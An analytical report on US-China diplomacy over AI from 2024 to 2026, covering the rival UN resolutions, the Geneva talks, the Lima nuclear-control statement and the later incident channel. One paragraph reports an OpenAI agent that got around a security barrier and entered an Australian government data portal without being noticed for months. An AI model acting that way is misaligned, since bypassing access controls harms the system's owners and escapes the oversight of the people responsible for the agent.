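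The second resolution gives safety less attention than the American one adopted in March. The Assembly reaffirmed the earlier resolution and repeated most of its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI, but did not discuss testing or incident reporting. It did ask governments to consider the benefits and risks of open-source AI, which anyone can adapt, and to act against algorithmic bias.

The two governments used non-discrimination for different purposes. In the American resolution it mainly protects people, for example from an automated system that treats them unfairly because of biased data. The Chinese resolution also condemns racism and bias, but its sixth paragraph calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which would protect companies and countries too. Beijing could cite that paragraph against American rules that stop a Chinese company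 from buying an American chip that a French company can buy. Washington could answer that the rules concern national security and that the resolution does not mention them.

The Chinese resolution, like the American one, recommends transferring technology only "on mutually agreed terms", although access to technology is where developing countries might have hoped for most from a Chinese text. The Assembly declared that countries should have "equal opportunities" to develop and use AI, but also called for respect for intellectual property. An exporter can therefore support the principle of equal opportunities and still turn down a particular sale.

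Beijing settled for softer language in the resolution than in its own Global AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative had opposed coercive measures, but the resolution expresses concern only about "actions inconsistent with international law", and Washington would deny that this describes its export controls. In Geneva the Chinese delegation wanted the UN to lead on the governance of AI, but the resolution supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN only in "international development cooperation". China may have accepted this wording to win American support, or to produce a text that so many countries could sponsor.

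The Chinese resolution also excludes military AI, in blunter terms than the American one. It "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". Neither text therefore covers nuclear command, autonomous weapons or military planning, the subjects on which a misjudgement between the two countries could do the most damage.

### Why the resolutions looked like rivals

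Each government had written its resolution about the part of AI policy where it thought it had most to offer. The United States could point to its safety work and its large group of allies, while China could present itself as the champion of countries without leading AI companies. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), published two weeks before the Chinese resolution passed, describes the two governments as competing for the approval of the Global South (roughly, the developing countries). It adds that American officials gave most of their attention to the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China.

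But countries could support both resolutions. The Assembly has 193 members, so with more than 120 sponsors for one resolution and more than 140 for the other, dozens of countries must have sponsored both. Washington and Beijing also had little reason not to co-sponsor each other's resolutions, which were not binding and did not mention export controls. Opposing an offer of help to poorer countries would have been hard to explain to those countries. The two governments were competing to be seen as the leader, and each could accept the other's resolution.

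In the White House's *Background Press Call on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), a senior American official later said that discussions on AI safety had "paved the way" for each country to co-sponsor the other's resolution. The Geneva meeting cannot explain China's support in March, which came before it. The official may have had earlier contacts in mind, because the two governments had been discussing a dialogue since before Woodside. The talks could more plausibly have contributed to American support in July, though a wish to return the favour would explain that just as well.

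### Was Geneva worth holding?

In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, the four participants who described a Chinese delegation preoccupied with export controls also recalled that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. But officials had described modest aims to reporters. The American delegation may have privately hoped for more, or the participants may have remembered the meeting as more disappointing than it was.

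China-US Focus gives a fuller account of what Beijing wanted, reporting that the Chinese delegation tried to reverse the tightening limits on technology and suggested that the two countries consider joint research and development on AI. The article gives no source for the joint research proposal. If Yang's team did make it, the Americans had already ruled it out before leaving for Geneva.

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the most developed criticism in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He argues that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI". In his account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The choice of Yang as chair supports this. The list of ministries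 supports it less well, since several of them dealt with technology every day, although nobody has published the names of the people they sent or how much they spoke.

Different delegates might not have helped much. Chinese engineers could have discussed how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but they could not have dropped their government's objection to the chip rules, and the Americans had no authority to relax those rules. Singer himself thinks Washington was right to reject any exchange of "chips for safety". The delegations could still have discussed testing while disagreeing about chips, but both governments would have had to consider the risk urgent, and in 2024 only one did.

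Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were as detached as they appeared. He told the Los Angeles Times that China's leading developers follow American AI closely and lag because they lack computing power, not because Beijing chose a different path. In his view, the Chinese may have treated extreme risk as an academic matter partly as a negotiating position. He spoke after two more years of progress in AI, so his account is better evidence about 2026 than about the day of the talks.

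Sullivan, who oversaw the policy, judges the meeting more favorably. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026), he concedes that it "didn’t produce any significant results" but calls holding it an important step. He also writes that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. If so, that was a useful result for a first meeting, but he does not name the areas, and neither readout lists any.

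Outside analysts who valued the channel mostly valued its potential. Manoj Harjani's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls the talks a precedent at a tense time. Harjani thought future rounds should concentrate on human control over nuclear weapons, a commitment that Washington had made in 2022 and was urging Beijing to match. He expected export controls to complicate any further meetings, and warned that a new Trump administration might suspend them. In June, Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, suggested that the governments could exchange information on how to align the most advanced AI systems with human values.

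The day after the readouts appeared, Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that "the real verdict" would be whether the talks continued, according to SecurityWeek.

### The second round

Sullivan spent 27 to 29 August in Beijing, the first visit by an American national security adviser in eight years, and held about 14 hours of meetings. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) reports that he and Wang agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The same sentence mentions a video call between theater commanders, and the two militaries soon settled its timing. Sullivan expected the call soon and described it as a very positive outcome of the visit.

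The American account is similar but more tentative. In the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024), Sullivan lists "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" among the subjects of his meetings. The White House *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) shows that he also raised AI safety and risk with Xi. But when a reporter asked what the administration still hoped to achieve with China by January, Sullivan named counternarcotics and military communication as specific goals and did not mention AI.

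By November, Biden's staff were no closer to setting a date for another round. At the briefing before the Lima summit, a senior official described the AI conversations so far as "difficult but productive" and did not mention a further meeting. Asked what Biden wanted from his last meeting with Xi, the official mentioned keeping channels working, "law enforcement and mil-mil in particular". Those two channels had achieved more that year than the AI channel, which had produced one meeting. China had restricted more than 55 drugs and chemicals and arrested hundreds of people, and the two militaries were again talking at every level.

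No second round took place before Biden left office on 20 January 2025. In his account of the administration's AI diplomacy, Sullivan mentions only the Geneva session and the presidents' Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest and treats the Lima statement as the most significant advance.

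Neither government has explained the delay. Timing was part of the reason, since the August agreement came less than ten weeks before an American election and Beijing had little reason to send a delegation to negotiate with officials who might soon leave office. The dispute over chips had not eased either, and in August Wang urged Sullivan to end the "suppression" of Chinese technology.

Officials may also have decided that their time was better spent on the Lima statement. Sullivan writes that it took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it must have begun before the Geneva meeting and continued after it. The two presidents could agree on a single sentence about nuclear weapons without Yang and Chhabra having to settle what "risk" meant. Sullivan and Wang already had a private channel for difficult subjects, so they would not have needed to send a second delegation to Geneva to discuss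 the statement.

In Lima, Sullivan told reporters that the incoming administration had given him no assurances about continuing the work. He recalled in 2026 that he had urged Donald Trump's team during the transition to "pick up that dialogue", but that they "didn’t seem particularly interested in it".

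## The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and the agreements of 2026

Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Both governments published the same commitment in almost the same words. According to the White House, the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use ...". In the English version from China's foreign ministry, they "stressed" the need. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints both readouts in full.

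The change of verb probably means little. The Chinese original, by 韩 and 杨 of the state news agency Xinhua, seems to use one verb meaning "affirm" or "confirm" for both international cooperation on AI and the nuclear commitment, so "stressed" looks like a translator's choice. Neither government's sentence on nuclear weapons mentions AI, although it comes in a passage about AI. Xinhua's short English report, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), made the meaning explicit by adding the words "instead of AI".

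The rest of the two passages differs more. Both governments described their dialogue on AI as candid and constructive, recalled that they had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions, and called for international cooperation and "AI for good". But only the American readout says the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". These points are missing from both the Chinese and English versions of China's readout.

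Beijing had also left risk out of its Woodside readout a year earlier. There is some evidence that Beijing accepted more in Lima than its readout stated. In October 2026 the state broadcaster reported that both presidents had confirmed in Lima that they would develop military AI prudently and responsibly (CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026)).

### How China came to agree

China had already warned of "strategic miscalculation" and damage to the global strategic balance in a 2021 position paper on military AI (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). But the paper contained no pledge about nuclear weapons.

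At a 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" makes the promise broad, because radar analysis and military advice both inform a decision. Washington urged Beijing to make the same promise, without success. In July 2024, China suspended arms control consultations because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

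China had another chance that September, when officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul for a summit on the responsible use of military AI. The summit's "Blueprint for Action" was non-binding, according to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Its nuclear clause followed the Western formula, calling for human control and involvement "for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", as quoted in GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. About 60 countries endorsed the document, but China did not.

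In October the Biden administration adopted a similar rule alongside a national security memorandum on AI. The rule, which GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions, barred American agencies from using AI to remove a person from the steps critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima sentence is narrower than any of these texts because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the work that informs it. China therefore agreed in November to less than it had turned down in September, and its position may not have changed much. It may also have preferred a sentence negotiated with Washington alone to a longer document drafted by other governments. Beijing has not explained its choice. When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether the Chinese position had moved, he replied, according to the White House transcript,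 "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

### What the sentence covers

A government would clearly break the commitment if it let a computer launch nuclear weapons without any person deciding to. It could still use AI to interpret satellite and radar data, choose targets, predict how an enemy would respond and recommend a launch. The two governments did not define "control" or "decision", and some cases are unclear. For example, a leader might order missiles to fire automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions and the capital stops responding. A human would have made a decision, but perhaps years before the launch and without knowing the circumstances.

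Early warning is a more ordinary problem. A hypothetical AI system repeatedly assesses whether an attack is under way, and each time the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. The system detects 99% of real attacks. When there is no attack, it raises a false alarm 1% of the time. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the assumed chance of an attack is far too high.

In a million assessments there would be 100 real attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 cases without an attack. Only 99 of the 10,098 alerts, or about 1%, would be real. A president who had heard that the system caught 99% of attacks might easily assume that an alert was almost certainly real and order a launch. That order would satisfy the Lima statement because a human gave it.

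Better technology helps, but even if engineers cut the rate of false alarms a hundredfold, an alert would still be wrong about half the time. Requiring confirmation from a second system with the original error rates would have much the same effect, provided that the two systems made their mistakes independently. Two AI models trained on similar data might well make the same mistake at once. The broader Seoul wording would keep people involved in the analysis, where they might notice an error but could also miss it.

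American forces came close to acting on such an error in 2026, according to a CNN report that CCTV News retold. They were preparing to stop and board a merchant ship that an intelligence report had identified as carrying nuclear material. An officer rechecked the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. Chinese state television has its own reasons for publicising American mistakes, and nobody was considering using nuclear weapons. But people were formally in charge throughout, and they caught the mistake only because one of them checked where the information had come from.

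### A cheap promise or a first step

The commitment arguably required neither government to give anything up. Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and few leaders would want to give a machine their most important power. The commitment is a line in two readouts rather than a treaty, and neither government can check whether the other is keeping to it. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Even an inspector who watched a launch exercise would see only that a person gave the order, not how far that person relied on a computer's advice.

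One point in the Lima statement's favour is that Beijing had never made such a statement before, as MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes, and had reportedly resisted any nuclear talks for months. Sullivan said that "you need to start somewhere", and that a simple principle was a good place to start. He was more worried that, in the long term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He also distinguished arms control, which limits how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction measures such as the Lima statement, which try to prevent mistakes.

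A public promise can be useful even if nobody can verify it. An officer or official who opposes automating part of the launch process can cite the president's words, and a government that abandoned the principle would have to explain why. But Sullivan's argument depends on someone building on the first step. He did not predict that China would, and for almost two years nobody did. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of September 2026, still calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

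### The talks resume under Trump

The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed in January 2025, according to Asia Society. When Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, Xi named AI as one of several areas for possible cooperation, but the two governments held no official talks on it that year.

In May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing, the United States and China agreed to resume their talks on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). This time trade negotiators took charge. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai thought that trade officials offered a more stable channel because they already met often, and expected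 the talks to turn towards export controls and the governance of AI models.

That arrangement solved one problem with the Geneva talks, since the delegations no longer needed a special reason to meet. It also gave responsibility for the subject to officials who do not command armed forces or test AI models, and tied it to the two governments' bargaining over tariffs.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices in September, just before Xi's state visit. Lonergan reports that the Americans proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

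### Two accounts of the September agreement

After the summit in Washington, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a further round of talks in the autumn. In a fact sheet quoted by Lonergan, the White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". Super intelligence is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term. On 29 September Trump ordered his government to adopt it, but Chinese officials continued to say "AI".

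The governments agreed that the dialogue would cover benefits as well as risks. In its account of the presidents' meeting, Beijing also said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In Geneva, the United States had complained that China was misusing AI. Beijing now described misuse as a shared problem and did not specify who was misusing AI or how.

The same Chinese account says that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan thinks this echoes the Lima statement, but the wording is closer to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, so Beijing may have been repeating its own policy. The phrase is also much vaguer than the Lima sentence, which at least identifies a particular act, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Almost everyone can agree that people should control AI in general.

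The Chinese foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, a step that bears on nuclear risk. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which reported the announcement, described the ministry's one-page statement as light on details.

### What counts as an incident

Neither government has published a definition of an AI incident. In a November speech reported by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent spoke of alerts about "serious incidents" but did not say what would make one serious. Such an incident might be an accident in a laboratory, an attack by criminals using an AI model, or a failure in a military system. Each government would be more willing to report some of these than others, and neither is likely to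 volunteer that its own early-warning software has malfunctioned.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data met a security barrier, found its own way around it and entered a government data portal. CCTV News reports that OpenAI did not notice until August and did not tell the Australians until 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing might have spent the summer wondering whether American intelligence was responsible. A channel between the two governments could have cleared this up only if Washington had known about the intrusion, so companies would have to detect such incidents quickly and report them to their governments.

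It is also uncertain whether the channel is working yet. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood it had begun operating. More than a month after the summit, Bessent said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

Lonergan argues that these steps should be judged as confidence-building measures, since they include no enforcement or verification and would not limit either country's AI or alter the balance of power between them. By that standard, the lack of inspections is not a serious flaw. The channel would be worth having if it stopped one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Cold War hotline is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their leaders could exchange messages.

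But China might stop answering the AI hotline in a crisis, when both governments would need it most. It cancelled talks between theater commanders in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Lonergan also points out that China sees AI as a threat to the Party's hold on power as well as to international security, so the two governments may not be worried about the same incidents, a difficulty that the Cold War negotiators did not face.

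### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. But the day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

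Bessent's wording varied within the same interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first rule might apply to a drone choosing a single target, or to software that decides where to send spare parts, but the last would allow AI to make every decision in a battle once a general had ordered the attack.

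All three versions go beyond the Lima statement because they include conventional weapons. But "involved" is a weaker word than "control", since it covers someone who presses a button to approve a list of targets that nobody has time to read.

The Chinese readout does not confirm the understanding. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. He does not mention military decisions, and the readout presents the remark as his own view, not as an agreement. The Chinese original, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), includes the same remark. It also reports that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", which the English report omits.

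Beijing's silence does not prove Bessent wrong, since its Lima readout also left out military AI and its state broadcaster later confirmed that part of the American account. But at Lima both governments published the nuclear sentence at once, while the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is one American official's description on television. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

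It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's account of the trip mentions a separate session. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the round, or they may have missed the date. If the conversation was the round, it revealed a disagreement about what should follow. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

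The dispute over chips continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
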